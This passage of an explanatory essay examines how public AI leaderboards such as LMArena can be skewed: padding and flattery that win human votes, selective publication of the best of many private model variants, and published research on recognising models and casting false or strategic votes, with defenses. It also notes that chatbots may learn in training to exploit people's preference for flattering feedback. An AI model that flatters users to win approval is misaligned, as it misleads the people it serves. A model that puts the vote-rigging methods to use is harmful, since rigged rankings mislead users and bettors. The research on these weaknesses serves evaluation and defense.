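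In the effort model from the first section, style control reduces the weight on appeal for listed features and leaves it unchanged for everything else. A developer who can no longer gain from longer answers can still gain from more charming ones. LMSYS pointed out that the method can control for almost any feature, including words typical of refusals or features that a language model extracts automatically. A count of hedging words could roughly measure confidence. But someone has to think of each feature first, and developers can look for unlisted ones in the meantime.

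The method can also remove credit for real merit. On a reasoning problem, a model that works through the steps writes a longer answer and is more likely to be right. If voters reward the correct answer, some of that reward is counted in the length coefficient, and the model loses credit for it. LMSYS gave this example and described its analysis as observational for that reason. Style-controlled scores are therefore estimates of how voters would judge the models if their answers looked alike, and they can be too high or too low.

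Arena still used style control in 2026, and since May of that year it has also corrected for position and company, as described earlier. The 140,000 conversations that accompany LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, collected between April and July 2025, include counts of tokens and formatting marks for style control, but no measure of tone. The style coefficients were fairly stable over time, but they don't carry over to every kind of task. In August 2025 Arena noticed that style had different effects on answers based on web searches, and returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model while it studied them.

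### Experts also reward padding

*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) tested whether length itself wins approval by changing the length of peer reviews without changing their content. The experiment, at the major AI conference NeurIPS 2022, asked researchers to judge the quality of the reviews, so the reviewers were the competitors.

The researchers took one review from each of ten papers and wrote a padded version of it. The padding repeated the summary in other sections, turned the headings into introductory sentences, spelled out the multiple-choice ratings in words and copied in the paper's abstract. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755 without adding anything useful. The 458 evaluators had all been reviewers or meta-reviewers (area chairs) at the same conference, but had not handled the paper whose review they evaluated. Each evaluator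 saw either the original or the padded version, chosen at random.

On a seven-point scale, the padded reviews averaged 4.29 and the originals 3.73. If we pick one rating of each version at random and split ties evenly, the padded review comes out ahead 64% of the time. That would equal a 100-point gap on Arena's scale, though no evaluator saw both versions side by side. Padding helped most when evaluators rated whether a review covered everything it should, adding 0.83 points on a five-point scale. Meta-reviewers, who judge reviews as part of their job, gave the padded versions an extra 0.39 points, compared with 0.58 from ordinary reviewers, but there were only 124 meta-reviewers, so the difference may be due to chance.

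Each evaluator saw a randomly chosen version, so better content can't explain the result, as it might on Arena. The evaluators were volunteers and nothing depended on their ratings, so they may have read less carefully than they would have for a real decision. But Arena's voters also have little at stake, and most of them know less about the subject, so padding that worked on conference reviewers would probably work on them too.

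The same study provides some evidence about flattery. Goldberg and colleagues also asked authors to rate the reviews of their own papers. They then compared pairs of reviews of the same paper, rated by the same author, in which one recommended acceptance and the other rejection. The reviews in each pair were similar in length and had received similar ratings from people other than the authors. In 418 such pairs, authors rated the favorable review 1.4 points higher on average, more than twice the effect of padding. Recommending acceptance is not quite the same as flattery, and some authors may have had good reason to think that the critical reviewer had misunderstood them. Still, the result suggests that people are poor judges of the quality of an opinion about their own work. Chatbot users often have to judge such opinions, for example when they ask for comments on an essay, and models may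 learn in training to exploit this.

### Does one leaderboard make all models alike?

If every developer pursues the same votes, their models might become interchangeable. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) tested this idea with a mathematical model and two and a half years of data.

In their model, each developer divides its investment among several capabilities, such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. Its payoff is

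utility = weighted average win rate against all rivals − cost of total investment

The evaluator sets the weights on the capabilities. Developers can have different production functions, which describe how much capability a developer gets from a given investment. Raman and colleagues prove that if returns to investment diminish quickly enough, there is an equilibrium, meaning a stable outcome in which no developer can do better by changing only its own investment.

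When all developers have the same production function, there is an equilibrium in which they all build models with the same capabilities. When their production functions are similar, and small changes don't upset the equilibrium, their models have nearly the same capabilities.

Developers may specialize when they are good at different things. Raman and colleagues give an example with two developers and two equally weighted capabilities, where each developer gets four times as much from investing in its own specialty. In equilibrium, each puts one unit into its specialty and nothing into the other capability. A little more investment in the specialty would raise the win rate just enough to cover the cost, while the same investment in the other capability would return only half its cost.

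Developers with different strengths can still build similar models. In another of their examples, two developers with very different production functions end up with almost the same mix of capabilities because the evaluator puts 65% of the weight on one capability and both find a way to supply it.

In the model, developers can also become equally good overall while keeping different strengths. This happens if developers who are behind in a capability can still improve it easily, and improve faster the further behind they are, while the leaders face diminishing returns.

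Raman and colleagues used data from 422 models on Arena between March 2024 and September 2026. They compared the scores of each developer's best model in eight categories, after adjusting for the developer's overall strength and each category's difficulty. The remaining strengths and weaknesses were hardly more alike across developers than if shuffled at random, although some developers resembled one another. Google's and Meta's models were relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations and relatively weak in coding and mathematics, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's fell into a different group.

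Some strengths lasted, with 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category staying on the same side of average in every quarter. Almost none would have if each quarter were an independent coin toss, but quarters are not independent, because a developer's best model can stay the same from one to the next. Overall specialization rose at first and then declined, which gives the simple view some support.

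Overall performance converged between July 2024 and September 2026. The gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models shrank by 53%, and the gap between the first and fiftieth by 66%. Developers improved most where they were furthest behind. Each extra 10 points behind the best rival in a category was associated with 4.8 points more improvement in the next release.

Customers also spread their use more widely among AI developers. Raman and colleagues looked at OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to models from many companies. They measured the effective number of AI developers whose models people used there, counting large shares more heavily. This number grew to 2.7 times its earlier level between January 2025 and August 2026. OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI use, and software picks the models for some of its traffic.

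These findings count against the view that a shared leaderboard makes all models alike, but they don't show what the leaderboard caused. Developers also compete for customers and on other tests, so they might have kept their different strengths without it. The study also provides little evidence about style. Its categories are kinds of tasks, so if every company taught its models to write long, cheerful answers, the models could sound the same and still differ in how well they code. In the mathematical model, anything that wins votes, including padding, counts as a capability.

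## What does a competitor gain by choosing which outputs are judged?

A developer can also raise its rating through best-of-N selection, publishing only the top-scoring version of a model, without changing how any version writes.

### How much does luck add?

If a developer enters two identical copies of a model under different code names, their scores will differ by luck because different visitors vote on each copy. The higher score equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. That average is correct in the long run, so publishing the higher score overstates the model by half the gap, on average. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, meaning luck typically moves it about that far, the gap averages 11 points and the overstatement about 6.

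With N copies, the best score stays below some level x only if all of them do:

P(best of N is below x) = F(x)^N

where F(x) is the chance that a single score is below x. One score has a 93.3% chance of being less than 15 points too high. The chance that this holds for all of 27 scores is 0.933 to the 27th power, or 15%. So the best of 27 identical copies is more than 15 points too high in 85% of cases, and on average it is 20 points too high.

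| Attempts | Average gain if the standard error is 10 points | Average gain if it is 6.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 27 | 20 | 13 |
| 50 | 22 | 14 |
| 100 | 25 | 16 |

The gain grows slowly with the number of attempts, and a developer would need about 600 attempts to double the gain from ten. More votes shrink the gain because they reduce the standard error. For a model facing evenly matched opponents, Singh and colleagues put that error at about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, which is 10 points after 1,200 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

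A gain of 20 points can reverse the order of two developers. Suppose one developer enters a model once, and its rival enters 27 identical copies of a model that is truly 10 points worse. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the rival's highest-scoring copy will rank above the better model about 80% of the time.

### Luck fades, but a better variant stays better

Real variants differ, for example in training data or friendliness of tone, and voters may prefer some to others. If they do, a competitor that chooses the top-scoring variant gains in two ways. Part of that variant's lead comes from luck and disappears as new people vote. The rest lasts because it reflects a real preference among Arena's voters.

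If s is the typical spread of the variants' true scores and e is the standard error, the average gain is

gain = c × √(s² + e²)

where c depends only on the number of attempts and is about 2 for 27. The lasting share of the gain is s² / (s² + e²). With both s and e at 10 points, the best of 27 gains 28 points on average and keeps half of them. With s at 20 points, it gains 45 and keeps 36.

Luck from the old votes disappears at once if the site discards them. If the site still counts them, halving the effect of that luck takes as many new votes as there were old ones.

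A developer with 27 variants may make a lasting gain by finding one that reasons better, or merely one whose answers are longer and more cheerful. Readers can't tell which from the score alone.

### Counting the private variants

Arena leaves private tests out of the data it publishes, so Singh and colleagues used a script to look for them. From January to March 2025, the script ran 5,864 battles on the site, about 150 a day. It asked the models who they were, then asked an easy question, such as what the capital of England is, and voted for a tie. Arena discards battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the script should have had little effect on the scores.

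The researchers traced 64 private models to ten organizations and could not trace another 14. Meta had 27, Google ten and Amazon seven. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for questions about images. No university had any. The exact count is uncertain because models can be wrong about who made them, and the researchers linked a few code names to Meta from only one or two replies.

The script showed how many variants there were but not how they scored. To measure the gain, the researchers entered their own models in March 2025. They submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small model from the AI company Cohere, without telling Arena they were identical. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, so the intervals overlap heavily. If these are the usual 95% intervals, two identical models would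 score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time.

The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, both finalists in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Their intervals also overlap slightly, but luck alone would produce such a gap only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer one version. This pair mostly illustrates the lasting gain, while the first illustrates the luck, but two pairs are far too few to show how large either usually is.

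### More variants also bring more data

A company that runs its own model on Arena sees every prompt that visitors send to it. Other developers could ask for 20% of the data involving their models. Singh and colleagues used records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers, to estimate how the data was shared out. OpenAI's models got 20.4% and Google's got 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download but can't always use freely, together got 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models got 8.9%.

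Private variants increase the share of prompts a company collects. Cohere's share rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one variant to three. The site also showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in 34% of the sampled battles, while no model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI exceeded about 3%. These peaks come from samples of one or two hundred battles a day. Picking the highest of many noisy figures inflates them, just as it inflates scores, but that can't account for a tenfold difference.

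Old prompts are useful because visitors submit some of them again. Of the prompts Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

The training experiment from the first section suggests how much the data could help a competitor. The model's ArenaHard win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% when Arena data made up 30% of the mixture, and to 49.9% at 70%, so most of the gain had come by 30%. The data didn't help on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where the same three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. A language model, GPT-4o, judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how many points the training would have gained with human voters.

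The last complaint concerns retired models. Arena listed 47 models as retired, but the researchers found 205 that had almost stopped appearing in battles. This affected 80% of proprietary models and 88% to 89% of open ones, a fairly modest difference. Retiring models can distort the scores of those that remain, because the kinds of questions visitors ask change over time. In a simulation with four models, removing one halfway through changed the final ranking.

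### Arena's reply

Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena. Cohere's newest model, Command A, ranked 19th at the time, according to The Logic. The authors disclosed that they had submitted models and that they began the study after noticing that one of theirs appeared in few battles. Their interest in the outcome is a reason to check their interpretation, but Arena did not dispute in its published reply that Meta had tested 27 variants.

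Arena objected most strongly to the claim that private testing could add 100 points or more. It said the original simulation drew scores from a bell curve with an arbitrarily chosen width, and that this width determined the size of the gain. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in.

The preprint gives inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points from ten variants in its summary and about 50 points from 20 in its main text. The larger figure may be left over from the simulation that Arena criticized, since the main text describes a new one that uses simulated battles. By the formula above, gaining 100 points from ten variants would require a spread of 65 points between versions of the same model, which seems too large, while gaining 50 points from 20 would require a spread of 27. The NeurIPS 2025 slides by Singh,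 Nan and colleagues include neither figure in their text. They rely on the tests with real models and a simulation of two developers, only one of which enters several variants.

The researchers and Arena differ little on how much a competitor can gain from luck alone. For 50 identical models with 3,000 votes each, the researchers' appendix puts the gain at 18 points, using an approximation that tends to overestimate it. The table above gives 14, and Arena found 11.

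The main dispute is whether the lasting gain, which comes from true differences between variants, counts as bias. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, criticized the original simulation for mixing these differences with luck, and said that helping to find the best model "is part of a benchmark's job!" In the preprint's appendix, the researchers treat the two separately but count both as bias. They calculate that if the variants' true scores have a spread of 20 points, the best of 50 gains about 56 points, and most of this remains however many people vote.

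Arena is right that the lasting part of the gain is not an error in the score, because voters do prefer the chosen variant. But the comparison between companies is still uneven, because a developer with one entry has no variants to choose from. Choosing the top-scoring variant also selects for whatever Arena's voters like, including appeal. The size of the gain depends on how much the scores of real variants differ, and Arena could settle that by publishing the private scores it holds.

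Arena's other objections were these:

- **Identical copies.** Arena said the two scores were within the margin of error and that the researchers had left the margins out. The paper now includes them. Arena is right that the scores don't show a difference between the models, but the researchers' point was that a developer could publish the luckier one.
- **Favoritism.** Arena said any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. It had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It gave no figures for Meta or Google, which had the most in the researchers' count.
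- **Secrecy.** Arena said its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. In the same reply it promised that a future version would state explicitly that developers could test several variants, which suggests that the old rules had not made this clear.
- **Open models.** Arena put their share of battles at 40.9% and accused the researchers of counting only 8.8%. The paper reports open-weight and open-source models separately, and its two figures add up to 38.6%, so there is little left to argue about.
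- **Training data.** Arena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts without human votes. That is a fair objection to any claim about Arena scores.
- **Unequal exposure.** Arena said it showed the best models more often to make the site more enjoyable, whoever had built them.

Sara Hooker, the head of Cohere Labs and a co-author of the paper, stood by it and told BetaKit that the leaderboard had shown "a clear pattern of unreliability in rankings". Arena had earlier stressed that it published only the score of the model a company released. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, found that answer disappointing because a company can still choose which model to release after seeing all the scores.

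### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Judging by its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena has fully adopted one of them.

| Recommendation | Current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant, with no withdrawals | No. Developers get the results privately and may withdraw an unreleased model |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No. Developers may test several, as far as Arena's systems allow |
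| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No. Arena may retire models that are unavailable, outdated, or both worse and dearer than others |
| Give more battles to pairs whose result is still uncertain | Partly. Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with exceptions |
| List all retired models | Yes |

Arena's main remedy for lucky scores is a temporary label. Under the rules that LMArena (2025) issued in May, if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, its model's score was "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. A developer could avoid the label by testing ten at a time. By April 2026 Arena had renamed the label "preliminary" and extended it to every privately tested model, but it had also replaced the 2,000-vote threshold with "enough fresh votes", which outsiders can't check.

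The label addresses luck but not the lasting gain. It may also come too late to matter, since a company announces its score on launch day, when the most people are paying attention.

The rules are stricter once a model is public. Its developer can't stop the test, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is. To be listed, a model must come from its original developer and be available to the public worldwide, as a download, through a paid interface for programmers or in a service such as ChatGPT. Arena can also list a model up to two weeks before its release if the developer publicly commits to a date. Arena waits for at least 1,000 votes before publishing a score, and the model must stay accessible for 30 days.

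Private testing still takes up much of LMArena. Every battle must include at least one public model, but only 20% must be between two public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased one. Outsiders may also find the leaderboard harder to audit than they expected. In May 2025 LMArena promised to share all the votes behind it from July, but under its current policy it promises to share only portions of the data.

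### Demonstrations and the attempts behind them

A product demonstration can be even more selective than a leaderboard, because viewers usually see a few successes and no score. In December 2023 Google released a video in which its new Gemini model appeared to watch a person's hands and chat about what it saw. Google then told Bloomberg that it had used still frames from the footage and typed prompts. In the video, Gemini recognizes a game of rock, paper, scissors from the gestures, but according to Google's written account, the model had received pictures of all three gestures together and a hint that they were part of a game. Google disclosed in the video's description that it had shortened the answers and removed delays, but not that the conversation had taken place in writing. Telling viewers how many attempts Google had made would not have corrected the impression that Gemini was watching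 the person and talking with them.

Meta's Llama 4 launch in 2025 is a better-documented case of selection, because Singh and colleagues counted 27 variants that Meta tested. A reader who knew that number could have estimated the most that luck would add to the best score on average. With 3,000 votes per variant, luck would add an average of 13 points if the variants were identical, and less if they were not. The reader could not have worked out how much Meta gained by finding a version that voters preferred.

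Readers could also use the full set of scores to estimate how much of a winner's lead is luck. Willison wanted a footnote for any model in first place, giving the number of variants its developer had tested and the scores of those it did not release. If the 27 scores had a standard deviation of 10 points and each had a standard error of 10, luck would explain all the differences, and the winner should eventually fall back to the average. If the standard deviation were 30 points, about 89% of the variance would come from real differences between the variants, and a winner 60 points above the average could expect to keep about 53 of those points.

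Most demonstrations show a success or a failure instead of a score. Suppose a video shows an AI agent booking a complicated trip without a mistake, and viewers wonder whether the agent succeeds 90% of the time or 5%. If the company filmed one attempt, the reliable agent was 18 times as likely to produce this video. If the company made ten attempts and would have shown any success, the unreliable agent had a 40% chance of producing one, so the reliable agent was only about 2.5 times as likely to do so. With 50 attempts, the unreliable agent had a 92% chance, so viewers learn almost nothing from the video about which agent they are watching. They would learn much more from the number of successes, since three in 50 would suggest a success rate of about 6%.

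Disclosure works only if everyone counts attempts the same way. A company could leave out rehearsals, or stop filming a run that started badly and not count it. Arena can count the variants tested on its own site, but a developer can first compare hundreds more using its own paid raters. This earlier selection doesn't inflate the Arena score through luck, because Arena's visitors vote afterwards, but it can still find the most appealing variant.

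## Can votes on a public leaderboard be manipulated?

Voters in Arena's anonymous battles can often guess which model wrote each answer, which lets them favor one company. They choose the prompt, and models differ in vocabulary, length and formatting. The site also reveals the names after each vote, so a patient voter can learn to recognize each model's style.

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) collected answers from 22 models and trained simple programs to recognize a target model by the words it used. With the most revealing kinds of prompts, the programs were right more than 95% of the time for most models. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because half of the test answers came from the target.

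Recognizing a model's answers is harder on the live site because, with about 130 models, any one model writes less than 1% of the answers. If a program wrongly flagged 5% of the other models' answers, about seven out of eight of its flags would be wrong. Votes based on those mistakes would mostly be wasted.

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) tried the harder task of telling 25 models apart, and their program was right 79% of the time. In tests with three models on answers from Arena itself, it correctly identified the model behind between 22 and 30 of every 30 answers. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) reports that image generators also leave recognizable patterns in their output.

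### How many false votes does it take?

Huang, Nasr and colleagues ran simulations on records of 1.7 million Arena votes. Their simulated manipulator voted for the target model whenever a program recognized it and otherwise did not vote.

| Change in rank | False votes | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

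Roughly a thousand votes can change the top of the ranking, but a manipulator needs tens of thousands of conversations to cast them, because the site picks the models and a given one appears in only about 1.5% of battles. The ratio of votes to conversations matches that percentage, so the vote counts seem to leave out votes that the manipulator wastes on misidentified answers.

Min and colleagues found that a manipulator can help a target model without waiting for it to appear in a battle. Arena estimates all the scores together, so each vote also affects models that took no part in the battle. For example, a vote against the model ranked just above the target helps the target, whichever model it was up against. A manipulator who uses every battle can raise a model's rank with a few hundred votes.

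The two studies count votes differently, which hides how much more efficient this is. Huang, Nasr and colleagues count only battles that include the target, while Min and colleagues count every battle. By Min and colleagues' count, a manipulator who waits for the target needs more than 10,000 votes to gain one place.

Larger gains still take many votes. When Min and colleagues assumed that the manipulator knew every model's name, 20,000 votes raised a target by about ten places on average, compared with four when the manipulator waited for the target to appear. The target gained five or six places even if the site never showed it. Adding 100,000 honest votes reduced the gain by only about one place. In a smaller simulation that corrected scores for answer length, targets still rose four places on average.

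### Why votes on other models matter

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to a voting rule called the Borda count. Under this rule, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every candidate below it on each ballot. Earlier research had shown that the Bradley–Terry model implicitly ranks candidates the same way.

Suppose four voters prefer A to B and six prefer B to A. B wins by 6 points to 4. Then a third candidate, C, enters. The four voters rank them A, C, B, and the six rank them B, A, C. A gets two points from each of the four and one from each of the six, for a total of 14. B gets two points from each of the six and none from the four, for 12. A now wins, although no voter has changed their preference between A and B.

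The same thing happens on a leaderboard. If each of the ten voters judges every pair once, A wins 14 of its 20 battles and B wins 12. When all pairs meet equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks competitors by their total wins, so A comes first. On Arena's scale, A would lead B by about 53 points. The model would predict that A wins 58% of its battles against B, but A won only 40%.

Adding C changes the order because A beat C ten times out of ten and B beat it only six times, which makes A look much stronger than B. If a single score per model described voters' preferences perfectly, adding C would not change the order of A and B, except by chance. Real Arena votes don't fit that assumption, so the other models on the leaderboard can affect how two models rank against each other.

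False votes can have the same effect. Suppose C was there from the start and the four voters really rank the candidates A, B, C. B then beats A by 16 points to 14. If the four still rank A first but pretend to prefer C to B, B drops to 12 points and A wins.

Copies of C also help A. Everyone prefers A to C, so each copy gives A ten more points, while B gets only six. A second copy would increase A's lead from two points to six.

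### How far can a model rise?

Fleisig and colleagues tested three kinds of manipulation on about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. In strategic voting, people cast false votes. In strategic nomination, someone adds copies of another model that make the target model look better. In strategic prompting, people vote honestly but choose prompts that suit the target model.

| Method | What the manipulator adds | Largest gain |
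|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting | Up to 10,000 false votes | 20 places |
| Strategic nomination | Up to ten copies of another model | 15 places |
| Strategic prompting | Up to 10,000 votes on favorable prompts | 15 places |
| Nomination and prompting together | Both of the above | 45 places |

Most models rose much less than these maximums. Strategic voting moved 23 of the 55 models up more than ten places, and nomination usually moved a model up one to seven places. In the combined test, which did not include false votes, only nine models rose more than ten places. The easiest models to move had several others just above them, so a few extra points moved them up many places.

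Smaller gains require fewer false votes. Moving a model up two or three places often took fewer than 2,000, or 2% of the total. The 20-place maximum came from a method that recalculates the scores for each vote. A much faster rule of thumb gained at most 15 places but worked better near the top, where it moved 15 models into the top five, compared with eight for the slower method.

People can change a model's ranking by choosing prompts strategically, even if they can't recognize the model. Adding battles in Hungarian moved the model Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th. Choosing prompts by other features, such as whether they involved mathematics or creativity, raised models by up to 14 places.

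Best-of-N selection may have inflated the prompting results. For each model, the researchers chose its best language from about 40, including some with as few as 20 battles, and then added copies of those battles. This would make a model that had been lucky in 20 battles look reliably good in that language. Models whose best language had fewer battles tended to gain more, as we would expect if luck played a part. New Hungarian prompts might help Reka Core less than copies of old ones.

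The form of nomination that the researchers tested would probably be hard to carry out on Arena, because Arena would have to list up to ten copies of the same model as separate entries. A company could more easily enter clones of its own models, but clones of other companies' models might help it more.

The mix of models affects the ranking even when nobody is cheating. Claude 3 Sonnet ranked two places higher with the other Claude models in the data than without them. Across all the models, the presence of one particular family could change another model's rank by one to four places. Removing the same number of battles at random reproduced some of these changes but not all.

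### How vulnerable is the live leaderboard?

All three teams used old votes and did not try to change the live rankings. Fleisig and colleagues also assumed in their main voting tests that the manipulator could identify the models. In a separate test, where guessing would have given 25% precision, they identified most open-weight models with more than 80% precision but OpenAI's models with only 40% to 50%.

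Manipulating a larger leaderboard takes more false votes. When Fleisig and colleagues varied their dataset from a quarter to twice its original size, the number of false votes needed for a given gain grew roughly in proportion. If that held for Arena's text leaderboard, which had 9.2 million votes in November 2026, raising a model two or three places would take 184,000 false votes, compared with 2,000 in the original dataset. This estimate is rough because the leaderboard is 92 times the size of that dataset. Arena's more specialized leaderboards, such as those for code and search, are closer in size to the datasets the researchers tested.

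A new model's score is easier to manipulate than these totals suggest. Arena can list a model after 1,000 votes. If the model had won half of its battles against evenly matched opponents, 60 false wins would raise its score by about 20 points, the gap between fifteenth and third place in November 2026. A model with 50,000 votes would need 3,000 false wins for the same gain. Arena may also show new and leading models more often, which would give a manipulator more chances to vote for them.

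Changing the leader takes even fewer votes when the top models are nearly tied. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that reversing three of the 57,477 votes in one Arena dataset changed which model ranked first, as did adding nine well-chosen votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, changed the leader by removing 0.003% of the votes.

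We can't infer from these figures how many votes a manipulator would need, because the researchers could search all the existing votes for the most influential ones. The figures do show that first place can mean very little when two models are almost tied. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required the lower model to overtake the higher one by more than the margin of error, the number of changes needed was 13 times higher on average.

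### Defenses against false votes

A site can't stop everyone from recognizing models, but it can make false votes expensive. Huang, Nasr and colleagues divide the cost of an attack into three parts:

cost = recognition program + accounts × cost per account + actions × cost per action

Without defenses, one account can cast all the votes, and manipulating the votes costs about $440, nearly all of it for the recognition program. Requiring people to log in with a phone number or an existing social media account raises the cost of each account. Limiting each account's activity increases the number of accounts needed. With a limit of 100 conversations per account, for example, moving the second-placed model to first would take 450 accounts.

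Arena had bot detection and rate limits before the study. Its developers worked with the researchers on further defenses, and by January 2025 they were adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated visitors. Requiring logins also affects honest users, who may ask different questions when they are no longer anonymous.

Another option is to ignore prompts that someone has already used. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimated that training the recognition program for each new prompt would cost about $2.20, which comes to $99,000 over 45,000 conversations. But Min and colleagues' program worked on prompts it had not seen in training, so one program might be enough for many prompts and the real cost could be much lower.

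Arena can also look for voters whose choices differ from everyone else's. This catches careless manipulators, but others can use the public ranking to vote like ordinary users most of the time. In one of Min and colleagues' tests, when a manipulator cast about 20% of the votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20% and the manipulator lost less than 15% of the gain. Publishing slightly wrong scores would expose people who copy the ranking, but also mislead honest readers.

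Min and colleagues also tried discarding every vote against a model with more than a 70% chance of winning, but the manipulator still gained six or seven places. This defense removes honest votes too, because a model with a 70% chance of winning should lose 30% of its battles.

### Defenses against skewed prompts and extra models

Bot detection and logins do little against strategic prompting, since every vote can come from a real person with an honest opinion. Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into groups, such as languages or topics, and giving each group equal weight. Extra Hungarian prompts would then make the Hungarian result more precise without increasing its weight.

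Equal weighting requires someone to decide on the groups, and a manipulator can still look for a topic within a group where the target does well. Small groups would also become attractive targets for false votes. If Hungarian counted as much as English, a few dozen false votes in Hungarian could have as much effect as thousands in English. Fleisig and colleagues proposed a more elaborate method that gives less weight to clusters of similar prompts and answers, but they did not test it on data.

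One defense that has been tested against added models is harmonic weighting. In an election, this gives one point for first place on a ballot, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. Inserting a candidate near the bottom of a ballot changes the scores much less than it does under the ordinary Borda count.

In the example with A, B and C, B wins again under the harmonic rule, by 7.33 points to 7. A second copy of C would produce a tie, and a third would put A ahead. So extra copies can still change the result, but the manipulator needs more of them.

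Arena's voters don't rank all the models, so Fleisig and colleagues ranked them by their head-to-head records and gave more weight to wins by higher-ranked models. They tried several mixtures of ordinary and harmonic weights:

| Harmonic share | Largest gain from nomination | Average best gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 places | 2.74 places |
| 50% | 10 places | 2.63 places |
| 75% | 8 places | 2.81 places |
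| 100% | 12 places | 4.39 places |

The researchers preferred the 75% mixture, which nearly halved the largest gain but slightly increased the average gain. It also reversed the order of roughly 40 of the 1,485 pairs of models in the original ranking. The 50% mixture reduced both the largest and the average gain, though by less than many organizers would want. The study did not test harmonic weighting against false votes or skewed prompts.

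Elections provide some evidence that the rule works. Kiribati has used the ordinary Borda count and Nauru the harmonic version. According to research that Fleisig and colleagues cite, politicians in both countries have tried strategic voting and nomination, but these tactics seem to have been far less effective in Nauru.

### Has anyone rigged Arena for money?

There is no well-documented case of successful vote rigging on Arena. In the January 2025 study, Arena said it was "not aware of any attempts" to manipulate the leaderboard, but this is weak evidence because a careful manipulator would be hard to detect. Someone later claimed on an internet forum to have rigged Arena's votes and made at least $10,000 betting on prediction markets. Arena reportedly replied that its defenses would have stopped a simple script, and the claim still appears to be unconfirmed.

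Prediction markets give outsiders a motive to manipulate votes. Polymarket takes bets on which company will have the top model on Arena's text leaderboard, and Kalshi on which model will be first. According to figures in DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026), trading in Polymarket's monthly contest peaked at $36.3 million in December 2025 and was $4.2 million in October 2026. These totals count a contract each time it changes hands, so the amount a manipulator could win is much smaller.

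Manipulation can be profitable even if it doesn't guarantee the result. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* gives the example of raising the chance of a favorable result from 20% to 70%, which is worth $50,000 on average to someone whose contracts would pay $100,000. The $440 attack on an undefended site would be very profitable, while one that cost $99,000 would lose money. Castle sells bot detection, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize the threat, but its reasoning is sound.

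The bettor also needs a close contest. On 24 November 2026, Google's models held the top three places on the version of the leaderboard that the markets use, and Polymarket's prices implied a 97% chance that Google would win that month. To change the winner, the bettor would have had to lift another company's model past all three.

False activity on a platform can be profitable even if the platform catches it. In June 2026, a burst of streams took Malcolm Todd's song "Earrings" to first place on Spotify's daily US chart. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi had put the chance of Todd having a number-one song that month at about 2.5%. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth, but Kalshi had already paid the traders who had bet on Todd. Nobody has shown that a bettor was behind the streams, and there is no evidence that Todd or his team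 were involved.

Castle recommends that markets wait for fraud checks before paying out. Under the rules for December 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket will instead use the leaderboard as it stands in the morning and at noon on 31 December. Both will use the version without style control, so a model that wins votes with longer answers keeps that advantage.

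## What happens when competitors judge one another?

An outsider has to get false votes past Arena's defenses to manipulate it. In peer review, competitors routinely get votes, because many reviewers have submitted papers of their own.

Suppose four authors submit one paper each, A, B, C and D, and two papers will be accepted. Each author ranks the other three papers, and the organizers combine the rankings with the Borda count, which gives a paper two points for each first-place ranking, one for each second and none for each last. Everyone else ranks A first. B is slightly better than C, and A's author ranks them in that order, but D's author honestly prefers C. If all four authors rank honestly, A gets six points, and B and C tie with three each. C's author can break the tie by ranking B last instead of second. B then drops to two points, and C is accepted along with A.

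This works only because the race was close. If D's author had also preferred B, B would have led C by four points to two, and C's author could not have closed the gap alone. Marking down a rival helps a reviewer most near the cutoff, and when the reviewer judges a large share of the field.

### The art exhibition game

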